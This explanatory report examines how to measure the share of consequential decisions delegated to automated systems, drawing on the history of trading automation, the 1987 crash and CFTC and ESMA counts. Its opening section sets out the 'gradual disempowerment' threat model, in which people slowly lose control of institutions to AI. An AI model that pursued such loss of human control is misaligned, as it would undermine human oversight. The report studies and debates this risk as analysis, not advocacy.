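# Tracking the share of consequential decisions delegated to automated systems

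## What it means to delegate a decision, and how the share is calculated

The delegation share is the fraction of a defined set of decisions that automated systems make instead of people. An exchange could calculate it for the orders it receives in a day, or an insurer for the claims it settles in a year. The share matters most for consequential decisions, which materially affect someone's money, rights, health or safety, or are very hard to reverse. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to track it because they fear that people and institutions could hand over many decisions, each for a good reason, and end up with little say in their own affairs.

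### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) grounds this fear in an account of why societies serve people at all. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee. This is partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems need people in order to run, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy depends on people as both customers and workers. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and its officials can refuse an order. A state that needs its citizens less can ignore them more easily, and the paper cites countries that live on oil revenue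 instead of taxes.

AI could remove the need for human participation in institutions. A firm that lets software pick its suppliers, because the software picks faster and better, is acting sensibly. A competitor that insists on strict human oversight loses ground, and in time either copies the first firm or shrinks. Ministries and armies face the same pressure from rival states. Each handover is defensible on its own, but together they weaken the dependence on people that kept institutions answerable to them. Companies that grow rich on automation can also lobby the state that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome gradual disempowerment, a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. It can happen even if every AI system involved does what its owner asked.

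*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI decision-makers replacing human managers even though nobody wants to give up authority, because a firm that refuses is immediately worse off. It adds that people lose the skills they would need to take back control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the delegation of key decisions to AI in its definition of lost human agency. One anonymous expert in the study worried more about the owners of AI systems than about the systems themselves, and imagined a world in which everybody delegates to tools from the same two companies.

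Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that drives the process forward. People interpret new technology, organise against it and fight over it, and Jedlička expects such conflict to divert or even reverse the trend. The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that pressure in one system undermines resistance in the next. But they do not show that resistance would fail, and Jedlička supports the view that it would matter with historical analogies rather than measurements. A long record of delegation shares would provide relevant evidence, since effective resistance ought to make the share level off or fall. A plateau could also have another cause, however, such as software that was not good enough.

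In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues thought that automated systems did only a small amount of economic decision-making, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics. One measure they propose is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. This fraction is hard to calculate because it is hard to define what counts as a decision.

### The stages of a decision

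*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task, so merely using a tool, such as a spreadsheet to add up a column, is not delegation. Even in this narrower sense, a person rarely delegates every part of a decision.

Research on organisations and research on automation divide decisions into slightly different stages. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), which explains how companies survive when the people running them do not own them, distinguishes initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the performance of those responsible. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Combining the two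 schemes gives five stages: gathering information, recommending, choosing, carrying out and reviewing.

Software can take over any of these stages without the others. A purchasing department might let a program collect prices and rank the bids while a manager picks the winner, or let the manager pick and the program place the order and check the deliveries. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, a system for executive coaches that sits at the top of a ten-level scale of automation for gathering and analysing cues from a conversation. It sits at level one for choosing a response and acting on it, both of which are left entirely to the coach. A cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!" goes further by recommending a single action, but the pilot still has to fly the aircraft. Traders often use the opposite arrangement, in which a person chooses the trade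 and an execution algorithm carries it out, usually by splitting it into small orders.

The effects of automating a decision depend on which stage is automated. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), drawing on earlier research, reports that automating information gathering, analysis and execution tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the choice itself. It also notes that people find the machine's errors harder to spot and correct as tasks grow more complex. A single share for the whole decision doesn't show which stages are automated, so a separate share for each stage is more informative where the data allow it. For example, software might gather the information for every purchase a firm makes and choose the supplier in a tenth of them.

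### The formula and what weighting does to it

The basic calculation is a plain ratio:

Delegation share = automated decisions ÷ all decisions in the stated set

This treats every decision alike. To take account of what is at stake, give each decision a weight and apply the same ratio to the weights:

Weighted share = total weight of automated decisions ÷ total weight of all decisions

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions in a month. Software makes 990 small ones, such as reordering stock, each with a weight of 1. People make the other ten, large ones such as whether to close a factory, each with a weight of 100. By count, the share delegated to software is 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%. By weight, it is 990 ÷ (990 + 1,000), or about 50%. Either figure could correctly be reported as the share.

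The weighted share depends heavily on the weight given to the large decisions. It is 91% if each has a weight of 10, and 9% if each has a weight of 1,000. Weighting is still useful because the simple count can barely change when important decisions are delegated. If the company hands five of its ten large decisions to software, the simple count rises from 99% to 99.5%, while the weighted share, at a weight of 100, rises from 50% to 75%.

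A weighted share can still mislead. If the company's software starts making 9,000 more small decisions that nobody used to make, such as adjusting prices every few minutes, the weighted share jumps from 50% to 91%, although no person has given up any decisions. A share can rise because automated systems take over decisions people used to make or because they make decisions nobody made before, and only the first is displacement. Anyone tracking a share over time therefore also needs the absolute number of human decisions.

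### Orders, order books and market makers

Trading has the longest measured record of decisions passing to machines, and it has its own vocabulary. An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order trades at the best available price, normally at once, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and may never trade. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares offered at $3.00, which might buy 500 at that price and the rest for more because the cheaper shares have run out. The order book is the set of orders still waiting to trade. *Limit Order Books* (2010) defines the bid as the highest price among the waiting buy orders, the ask as the lowest among the sell orders, and the spread as the gap between them. A market maker, according to the SEC's *Market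 Maker* page, is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. It earns money by selling for slightly more than it pays.

### Three choices behind every figure

Anyone who calculates a delegation share has to choose what counts as a decision, what counts as automated, and how to weight the results. In trading, for example, the share depends heavily on each of these choices.

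Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 50,000 shares and uses an execution algorithm, which sends 500 orders of 100 shares each. If each order counts as a decision, software made all 500 and the delegated share is 100%. The share is zero if only the choice to sell counts, since a person made it, and 500 out of 501 if both kinds of decision count. The lower-level decisions are usually easier to observe, because an exchange receives the orders but no record of the conversation that led to them. Counting at that level also tends to produce a higher share, because software can easily split one choice into many.

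The word "automated" also needs a definition. Under EU law, trading is algorithmic when a computer determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, includes software that slices an order before execution but excludes software that only selects a venue and forwards the order unchanged. The British definition, in the Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *algorithmic trading*, also excludes pure routing. Under the British rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as "limited" if an automated system makes decisions at any one stage, from initiating an order to executing it.

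By that test the fund manager's sale is algorithmic, even though a human chose the stock, the amount and the day. Kulveit and colleagues ask for a much narrower measure, covering only decisions that AI primarily makes, and under their wording the same sale would probably count as human. The broad test is sensible for a regulator supervising software that could go wrong, but a share calculated with it is not evidence that people have stopped choosing. Published figures for US futures and European shares should therefore be accompanied by their definitions.

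A strict rule can instead undercount delegation. If any human signature makes a decision human, the share stays at zero even when a clerk approves 400 machine recommendations an hour. Approving recommendations without independently judging them is rubber-stamping, and it allows decisions to shift to the machine with no change in the paperwork.

In a market, the obvious way to weight decisions is by the value of each trade. Decisions elsewhere have no common unit. Tomašev and colleagues list characteristics of a task that could serve as weights, including criticality (how bad the consequences of failure would be) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). They class a completed financial trade as irreversible and a drafted email as reversible, but they don't say how to weigh criticality against reversibility. Money is a poor substitute because a refused benefit of $400 can matter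 more to a household than a $4 million trade does to a large fund, yet weighting by dollars would count the refusal one ten-thousandth as much.

### High share, full control

Most exchanges rank orders by price-time priority. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that the buy order with the highest price and the sell order with the lowest price go first, and that the earlier order wins a tie. On an electronic exchange, a computer applies this rule to every order, so the delegation share for the decision "who trades next" is 100%. Hardly anyone would conclude that humans have lost control of this decision, because people wrote the rule, it fits in one sentence, an auditor can check any match against it, and the exchange or its regulator can replace it.

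Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and the authority they have granted, and that delegation becomes disempowerment only when that ability is permanently lost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, likewise holds that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering or even a problem. Large companies have long depended on the same distinction between delegating decisions and losing control. Fama and Jensen observed that managers initiate and implement decisions while others ratify and monitor them. Shareholders can therefore delegate nearly everything about running the firm, provided that somebody other than the managers can reject proposals and judge the results.

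A low share with little human control is just as possible. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally decide everything but ask AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. If only final decisions were counted, the delegated share would be zero.

The share measures how far human participation has fallen. The disempowerment argument takes that fall as a premise, but its conclusion, that people lose control, needs separate evidence. The two may well be connected. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee closely. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many AI agents (systems that plan and act toward a goal with little step-by-step direction) one expert can supervise without fatigue and with few errors. If there is such a limit, a share that rises far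 enough could remove the control that made the early delegations safe. Testing that would require a measure of control to compare with the share, and there is little theory on how to build one. Sienicki and Sienicki express effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but state that the scale has not been calibrated.

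## How stock and futures trading passed to machines, 1976 to 2010

In the mid-1970s, people made nearly every decision in a US stock trade. An investor chose what to buy, a broker chose where to send the order, and a specialist on the exchange floor set the price. The specialist was the only dealer allowed to make the market in a given stock, and in return had to keep trading orderly by buying and selling for their own account. By 2010, software usually chose the venue, timing and price, and for some traders it also chose what to buy.

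### Delivering the order

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began by automating the delivery of orders. In 1968, trading of about 15 million shares a day had nearly overwhelmed its member firms with paperwork. The NYSE's *The Central Market System* (1976) describes a four-year, $36.6 million programme to automate the parts of the floor that did not depend on human judgment. One result was the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which started with three brokerage firms on 1 March 1976. DOT carried market orders for 100 shares from a broker's office to the specialist's post, where the specialist still decided the price, and sent back a report of the trade.

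The exchange described DOT as, in effect, its response to competitors' automatic trading systems. The Pacific Coast Exchange had introduced one in 1968 that executed very small orders by computer. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, investors liked its speed, partly because a slow manual trade was as likely to get a worse price than the one quoted as a better one.

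The NYSE resisted automatic execution. Its chairman said in 1980 that its technology respected human judgment in executing trades, and the exchange kept to that policy while it computerised almost everything around the specialist. It raised the limit on electronically delivered orders to 2,000 shares in 1984 and later moved the specialists' paper order books onto screens. Even in the early 1990s, as the economist Larry Harris told the SEC Historical Society, specialists "still had to basically press the button". A person still formally executed each trade, but pressing a button is weak evidence of judgment. By 1987, if a specialist did not report a DOT trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it anyway at a reference price (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

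### Deciding when to sell

Fast delivery of orders made program trading practical, in which a computer helps a firm trade a whole basket of stocks when certain conditions hold. Two such strategies mattered in 1987. Both used stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500.

Index arbitrage exploits gaps between the prices of index futures and the stocks in the index. If the futures are cheaper, the arbitrageur buys futures and sells stocks. This normally closes the gap, but it also passes selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

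Portfolio insurance was meant to limit an investor's losses. A computer model calculated how to split a portfolio between stocks and cash at each level of the market, with less in stocks as prices fell. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of the stocks themselves, because futures were cheaper to trade and many insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares. The decision of when and how much to sell passed to the model, but people still chose to adopt the strategy, ran the model periodically and placed the orders.

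Portfolio insurance imitated a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the official inquiry's staff recalls that it was supposed to cost less than buying real puts. But no one had promised in advance to bear a portfolio insurer's losses, as the seller of a put does, so the insurer had to find a buyer while the market was falling.

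That is harder when many investors follow the same rule. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that a typical model required investors to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%. Suppose that insurers manage $60 billion of stock and sell 2% of it, or $1.2 billion, for each 1% that the market falls, and that every $2.4 billion of selling pushes the market down by another 1%.

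Bad news now lowers the market by 5%. The insurers sell $6 billion, which lowers it by a further 2.5%. They respond by selling $3 billion more, which lowers it by 1.25%, and so on. Each round is half the size of the last, so the total fall approaches 10%, double what the news caused, and total sales approach $12 billion. In general:

Total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the further fall, in percentage points, caused by the selling that a 1% fall triggers. It is 0.5 in the example and grows with the amount of money under the rule. With $15 billion insured, k is 0.125 and the market falls 5.7% in total. With $90 billion, k is 0.75 and the total fall is 20%. At $120 billion, k reaches 1 and the selling continues until the insurers run out of stock or new buyers appear. The price effect in this example is invented, and in a real market it depends on how many people are willing to buy.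 But insured assets did more than quadruple during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the danger on 12 October 1987, citing concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

### The crash of 19 October 1987

The decline began with ordinary news two days later, on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a larger trade deficit than expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which hurt the shares of likely targets. Over three days the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 250 points, or about 10%. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $530 million on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

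The task force calculated that by Friday's close the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of stock, although their models called for sales of at least $12 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stock on Monday. Other professional traders could work out that this selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell to repay departing customers.

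On Monday morning, almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in DOT before the market opened. Many specialists could not find enough buyers and delayed opening their stocks, so the published indices still used Friday's prices for those stocks. Futures had already dropped, so they looked very cheap against these stale prices. Index arbitrageurs sent orders to sell stock at whatever price was available, which turned out to be far lower than they expected. They then rushed to buy futures, and the market briefly rallied.

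Portfolio insurers overwhelmed the rally by selling about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stock between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m., while the Dow fell by almost 9%. By then DOT was having trouble handling orders for 396 million shares, and the printers at some trading posts could not keep up. Arbitrageurs who no longer trusted DOT to execute their orders withdrew and stopped buying futures. Futures prices fell so far below stock prices that buyers of stocks were deterred too. The Dow dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed down 508 points, or 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss.

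The specialists, the NYSE's human market makers, could not have absorbed this selling. The task force estimated their buying power at no more than $3 billion, on a day when investors traded about $21 billion of stock on the exchange. Specialists as a group bought $486 million of stock that day, but in a sample of 50 large stocks, 30% of them were net sellers, and 82% were net sellers on Tuesday.

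The market came closest to breaking down around midday on Tuesday, when many stocks had stopped trading and rumours spread that a clearing house, which guarantees trades, might fail. The Federal Reserve had publicly promised cash that morning, and many companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. These steps helped end the panic, and exchanges later adopted circuit breakers.

### How much portfolio insurance explains

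On Monday, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three of the insurers also sold just under $2 billion of stock. These sales totaled about $6 billion, or 15% of the roughly $41 billion traded in the two markets.

These shares are far larger than the share of US stock that portfolio insurance covered. The task force's figures imply that all publicly owned US stock was worth about $3.75 trillion before the crash, and that portfolio insurance covered only around 2% of it. Measuring delegation by the value of the assets would therefore have shown a negligible share. The rule mattered because it made its followers sell at the same time, when few others wanted to buy.

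*Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls the "cascade theory" perhaps the most widely held explanation. In this theory, portfolio insurance pushed down futures prices, index arbitrage carried the fall into stocks, and lower stock prices set off more selling by portfolio insurers. The task force's account is similar but gives a large role to mutual funds and to traders who sold in anticipation.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates US futures markets, disagreed. It held that the cascade could explain at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and stock prices, and that this adjustment resulted from a general fall in what investors thought stocks were worth. Its acting chairman said the trading records did not show the pattern the theory required. An inquiry by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the insurers' futures traded, concluded that portfolio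 insurance was one of many sources of selling. The SEC's chairman, Ruder (1988), blamed institutional selling for much of the opening decline, but blamed panic and a lack of buyers for the decline in the final hour.

Counting the insurers' own trades cannot settle this, since some people sold only because they expected the insurers to sell, and others may have misread the insurers' trades. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, noted the view that investors could not tell mechanical selling from selling by people who knew something. But foreign markets also fell heavily, and London was already down 10% before New York opened on Monday.

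When the Chicago exchange halted futures trading at 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures reopened, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This fits the cascade theory, but the halt also removed the alarming futures prices from everyone's screens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the insurers' selling. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the decline rather than starting it, though nobody has established by how much.

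Delegation was also incomplete, which may have helped. The formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the week, but recorded sales were about $14 billion, partly because some clients changed their plans and partly because the market could not absorb more. Software that followed the formulas exactly would have tried to sell the rest.

### Matching orders and quoting prices

The next decision to be automated was who trades with whom, and at what price. A matching engine is a computer that pairs buy and sell orders under a fixed rule, usually price-time priority, without a dealer's approval. Gorham (2011) lists Intex (October 1984) as the first fully electronic derivatives exchange. That year NASDAQ, then a network of dealers connected by screens and telephones, introduced automatic execution for small orders. In the 1987 crash, however, some NASDAQ dealers stopped answering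 their telephones, and safety features shut down automatic execution in many stocks for much of the day.

Electronic matching spread through US share trading in the late 1990s. The SEC's Order Handling Rules, adopted in 1996, required dealers to show more of their customers' orders to the public. According to Mondo Visione, new electronic venues such as Island and Archipelago appeared soon afterwards and joined the older Instinet in competing for NASDAQ trades.

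Decimal prices then changed the economics of market making. US exchanges had long quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and later in sixteenths, and in 2001 they moved to cents. The smallest possible spread had been 12.5 cents under eighths and was now one cent, so a dealer who bought and resold 1,000 shares at that spread earned $10 instead of $125. A person could once make a living from a modest number of trades, but the smaller margin favoured whoever could make an enormous number at almost no cost each. Decimal prices also made it cheaper for large investors to split their orders, so brokers increasingly let execution algorithms choose the size, timing and destination of each piece. The average trade in NYSE-listed stocks shrank from 724 shares in 2005 to 268 in 2009.

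In early 2003 the NYSE automated another of the specialists' tasks, publishing the best available prices. Specialists had done this by hand, but software now updated the quote whenever the order book changed.

### Regulation NMS and the end of the specialist's role

An older rule had protected the NYSE floor from faster rivals. If the floor displayed the best price, other venues were not supposed to trade at a worse one, even though a human on the floor might take many seconds to respond to an order. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which limited this protection to quotes that a computer could execute automatically. A market that relied on people became a "slow market", which others could legally ignore (Flanagan, 2013, *Market Structure Changes Assessed*).

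The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the exchange's average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, while its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. Orders were now spread over dozens of venues, and brokers used software to find the best price and send each order there, so the choice of venue was largely automated too.

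The SEC observed that on many venues high-frequency trading firms had largely replaced the specialists and market makers who had formal obligations to the market. These firms' programs post prices to buy and sell, revise them many times a second and often collect a small rebate from the exchange for each trade. The decisions to offer a price and to stop offering one thus passed to machines. Most of the new firms had no duty to stay in the market during a crisis. Specialists did, but in 1987 that duty had not stopped many of them from selling.

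### Could anyone have declined?

Firms automated because it was cheaper and faster, and because their competitors were doing it. The Chicago Fed's *Market Structure, Incentives and Fragility* (2014) lists regulation alongside competition and technology as a cause of high-speed trading, and the history of the NYSE shows how much regulation mattered. The exchange refused automatic execution for three decades after its rivals adopted it, yet its share of trading in its listed stocks fell only from 86.4% in early 1976 to 79.1% in 2005. Its dominance helped it keep that share, since buyers go where the sellers are, but so did rules that kept its stocks off NASDAQ and protected its slow quotes. The exchange could not keep refusing once the SEC removed the protection for slow quotes.

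This history qualifies the gradual disempowerment argument, in which a firm that insists on human decisions loses ground. Firms did face that pressure, but for a long time rules shielded the largest stock exchange in the world from it. Regulators could have kept those rules, though investors would have gone on waiting for slower trades, and nearly everyone who commented on the SEC's proposal thought the protection of manual quotes was badly out of date. A single specialist firm could only automate or lose its business to firms that had.

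Investors had more choice. No pension fund had to buy portfolio insurance, and the 2% figure shows that most money stayed out of it, but staying out did not protect anyone from the crash. In 2010, an investor could still pick every stock personally but could hardly avoid having software execute the trade.

### What investors gained, and what it cost

Trading became much cheaper. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) found that spreads and commissions had fallen substantially and that more shares were available at the best quoted prices. Spreads on small companies' shares improved less consistently. Knight Capital, a trading firm with a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned the paper, but its authors kept editorial control.

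Decimal prices and new rules arrived in the same years as algorithmic trading, so falling costs alone do not show that algorithms were responsible. *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?* (2013) makes this point and gives the most weight to studies that isolate a single change. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld did this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, which examines the NYSE's introduction of automated quotes in 2003. Different stocks got automated quotes at different times, so the economists could compare stocks that had them with stocks that did not yet. The new quotes gave algorithms faster information, and spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies. This is good evidence that algorithmic trading lowered costs for those shares in a fairly calm year.

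The harms of algorithmic trading are harder to see in averages because they are concentrated in periods of market stress. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but cited studies finding that some types made periods of stress worse. The stock market's systems coped with the 2008 financial crisis, which Angel and colleagues contrast with the breakdowns of 1987. They also warned in February 2010, ten weeks before the flash crash, that no market-wide system existed to deal with a computer-generated meltdown as it happened.

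## Counting automated trades in US futures and European shares

By 2010, software carried out most of the steps between an investor's choice and a finished trade. Its share of trading was hard to measure because records of prices and quantities do not show whether a person or a program sent an order. Two detailed official counts come from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps coordinate financial supervision in the EU. They define automation differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

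### The tag on every futures order

CME Group owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and three other US futures exchanges. Since 5 June 2011 it has required every order on Globex, its electronic trading platform, to carry a label for how the order was entered. The label is tag 1028 in FIX, a standard format for trading messages, and must be either Y for manual or N for automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) announced that the requirement would become a formal exchange rule that October.

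The trader or firm that sends the order fills in the tag. If a customer reaches Globex through a clearing member (a firm that guarantees the customer's trades), the clearing member is responsible for the tag's accuracy. The count therefore depends on what traders declare, though the exchange can demand their electronic records, which firms must keep for at least five years.

Under CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), an order is manual only if a person enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the matching engine at once. If a person types in an order and an execution algorithm then manages its submission, the correct tag is N (automated). All its contracts therefore count towards the automated total, although a person chose the trade.

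The tag can also miss automation. An order counts as manual if a trader types it in, even if that trader has followed a computer model's every recommendation for years. Because the tag records how an order reached the exchange, it is a reasonable guide to whether a person or a machine executed the order, but a poor guide to which of them chose it.

Other exchanges have adopted the same label. ICE Futures U.S., a competing exchange, explains how it uses the label in *Tag 1028 ("Manual Order Indicator") Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A failed CFTC proposal to register some automated traders would have identified them in another way.

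### Automated futures trading from 2012 to 2018

CFTC researchers Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, divided the volume on CME Group's exchanges into automated, manual and non-electronic trading. Non-electronic trading covers the trading pits and large trades that two parties negotiate privately. Their data run from November 2012 to October 2018, and their latest paper compares the last two years with the two years before.

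| Product group | Automated share, Nov 2014 to Oct 2016 | Automated share, Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Grain and oilseed | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| Livestock | 45.8% | 59.5% |

Across all products, their figures add up to an automated share of about 65% in the earlier period and 70% in the later one. The markets that started with less automation mostly caught up, while foreign exchange, already above 80%, barely changed. In a few small markets, people still did most of the trading. The automated share was 23% in dairy futures and zero in electricity futures, where all trading took place off the electronic platform.

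In Nasdaq 100 futures, the share fell from 77.1% to 74.0%. In S&P 500 and crude oil futures, the average was higher in the later period than in the earlier one, but trading between two automated parties declined significantly during those last two years. Haynes and Roberts leave the cause to future research.

The share alone also does not show whether software replaced people. Multiplying each share by the number of contracts traded gives a rough volume for each group. Each trade has a buyer and a seller, so each side counts as half.

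| Futures contract | Automated share | Manual volume, millions of contracts | Automated volume, millions of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 60.4% → 69.4% | 166 → 176 | 274 → 429 |
| Live cattle | 46.1% → 60.4% | 13 → 13 | 12 → 19 |
| E-mini S&P 500 | 70.3% → 72.9% | 264 → 211 | 626 → 580 |
| E-mini Nasdaq 100 | 77.1% → 74.0% | 30 → 45 | 103 → 130 |

A change in the automated share of trading doesn't show whether manual or automated trading grew or shrank. In crude oil futures, manual trading rose slightly between the two periods, but its share fell because automated trading grew much faster. In S&P 500 futures, both kinds of trading fell, and the automated share rose because manual trading fell more. In Nasdaq futures, both kinds grew, and the automated share fell because manual trading jumped.

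Haynes and Roberts infer that trading between automated parties grew mostly because manual traders switched to software or because automated firms traded more. For crude oil and cattle, the volumes suggest the second explanation. If many manual traders had switched, manual volume should have dropped, unless others replaced them.

Volume also gives extra weight to traders who buy and sell quickly. For many products, Haynes and Roberts found that large automated traders typically held a position for much less than a day, and often for less than a minute. Large manual traders held theirs much longer. Suppose a pension fund buys 100 contracts and keeps them for three months, while a market maker's program buys and resells 100 contracts 50 times in one day. The fund adds 100 contracts to the volume and the program adds 10,000, but the program's trades leave no position at the end of the day. So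 even if automated trades make up 70% of volume, people could have chosen most of the positions held overnight.

Another CFTC staff study (2019) looked at whether automation had made prices less stable. It covered 30 futures contracts from January 2013 to December 2018 and found that volatility, measured with end-of-day prices, did not rise as automated orders spread. The staff did not study moves within the day. A contract could lose 8% at 11:00 and recover by 11:20 without affecting the closing price, and fast programs are most likely to disrupt prices over such short periods. The evidence from daily prices is also limited, because volatility depends heavily on economic news and a few quiet years could hide an effect of automation.

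### How often machines trade with machines

A trade has two sides, so an automated share can refer to sides or to whole trades. Let *a* be the fraction of sides that software submits, and suppose that buyers and sellers pair up at random. Then:

Machine with machine = *a*²

Machine with human = 2*a*(1 − *a*)

Human with human = (1 − *a*)²

If 75% of the sides are automated, 56% of trades are between two machines, 38% are between a machine and a person, and 6% are between two people. This market is 56% automated if we count trades with machines on both sides, 75% if we count sides, and 94% if we count trades with a machine on at least one side.

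Haynes and Roberts published figures on how often machines and people traded with each other, so the assumption of random pairing can be tested. In S&P 500 futures, 72.9% of volume was automated between 2016 and 2018. Random pairing would put 53% of trades between machines, 40% between a machine and a person, and 7% between people. The actual figures were 55.3%, 35.1% and 8.9%, so machines traded with machines, and people with people, a little more often than they would by chance.

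This seems to be because the contract has two pools of trading. Most trades are outright purchases or sales of a single contract, and 77% of that volume was automated. The rest are spread trades, which combine contracts with different expiry dates, for example when an investor replaces a contract that is about to expire. Only 32% of spread volume was automated. Within each pool, the published figures match random pairing almost exactly. For spread trades, random pairing would produce 10% between machines, 43% mixed and 46% between people, and the actual split was 10%, 44% and 46%. This suggests that programs in this market neither sought out nor avoided human counterparties, as one would expect if the matching engine ignores the tag.

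As trading is automated, the share of trades between two people falls faster than the human share of all trade sides. If people go from taking 50% of sides to 25%, and traders are paired at random, trades between two people fall from 25% of the total to about 6%. In live cattle futures, these trades fell from 27.5% of volume to 16.0% between the two periods, and in Japanese yen futures they made up only 2.3% by the second. An indicator based on them would respond early to automation, but it would approach zero while people still submitted a substantial share of orders, so a reader could easily conclude that people had left the market.

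### High-frequency trading in European shares in 2013

ESMA set out to measure high-frequency trading, meaning trading by programs that react very fast, send many orders and hold positions briefly. This category is narrower than the CFTC's. It would normally exclude a pension fund's execution algorithm, although CME's tag marks that algorithm's orders as automated.

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), ESMA economists Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues studied 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. There was no agreed way to identify high-frequency trading, so they used two definitions and measured each in three ways.

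| High-frequency share of | By the firm's main business | By the lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

The definition by main business counts all trading by firms that specialise in high-frequency trading, including some slow trading. It leaves out all other firms, including investment banks with fast trading desks. Bouveret and colleagues judged this omission to be the larger error and treated these figures as a lower bound.

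The definition by order lifetime is based on how quickly a firm changes or cancels its orders in a particular stock. If enough of them are short-lived, all of the firm's trading in that stock counts as high-frequency, so the same firm can qualify in one stock and not in another. This definition does capture the banks, but it tends to capture too much of their trading. Suppose a bank trades €100 million of a stock, €20 million through a fast desk and the rest through slower orders for clients. The definition by main business counts none of it, and the definition by order lifetime counts all of it. Bouveret and colleagues therefore considered the higher figures a probable upper bound.

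Investment banks account for most of the gap. They contribute 22 of the 43 percentage points by value, 23 of the 49 by number of trades and 19 of the 76 by number of orders. The specialist firms contribute 19 points by value under the lifetime definition, compared with 24 under the other definition, because in some stocks they did not trade fast enough to qualify. All remaining firms add 2 points. If only a fifth of the banks' trading was truly high-frequency, adding it to the specialists' 24% would give about 28%, near the bottom of the 24–43% range.

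No natural boundary separates fast firms from slow ones. The specialists changed or cancelled 40% of their orders within 0.2 seconds, while banks took up to 5 seconds to do the same. But the quickest quarter of the banks were faster than the typical specialist. Any cutoff in milliseconds is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it changes the result.

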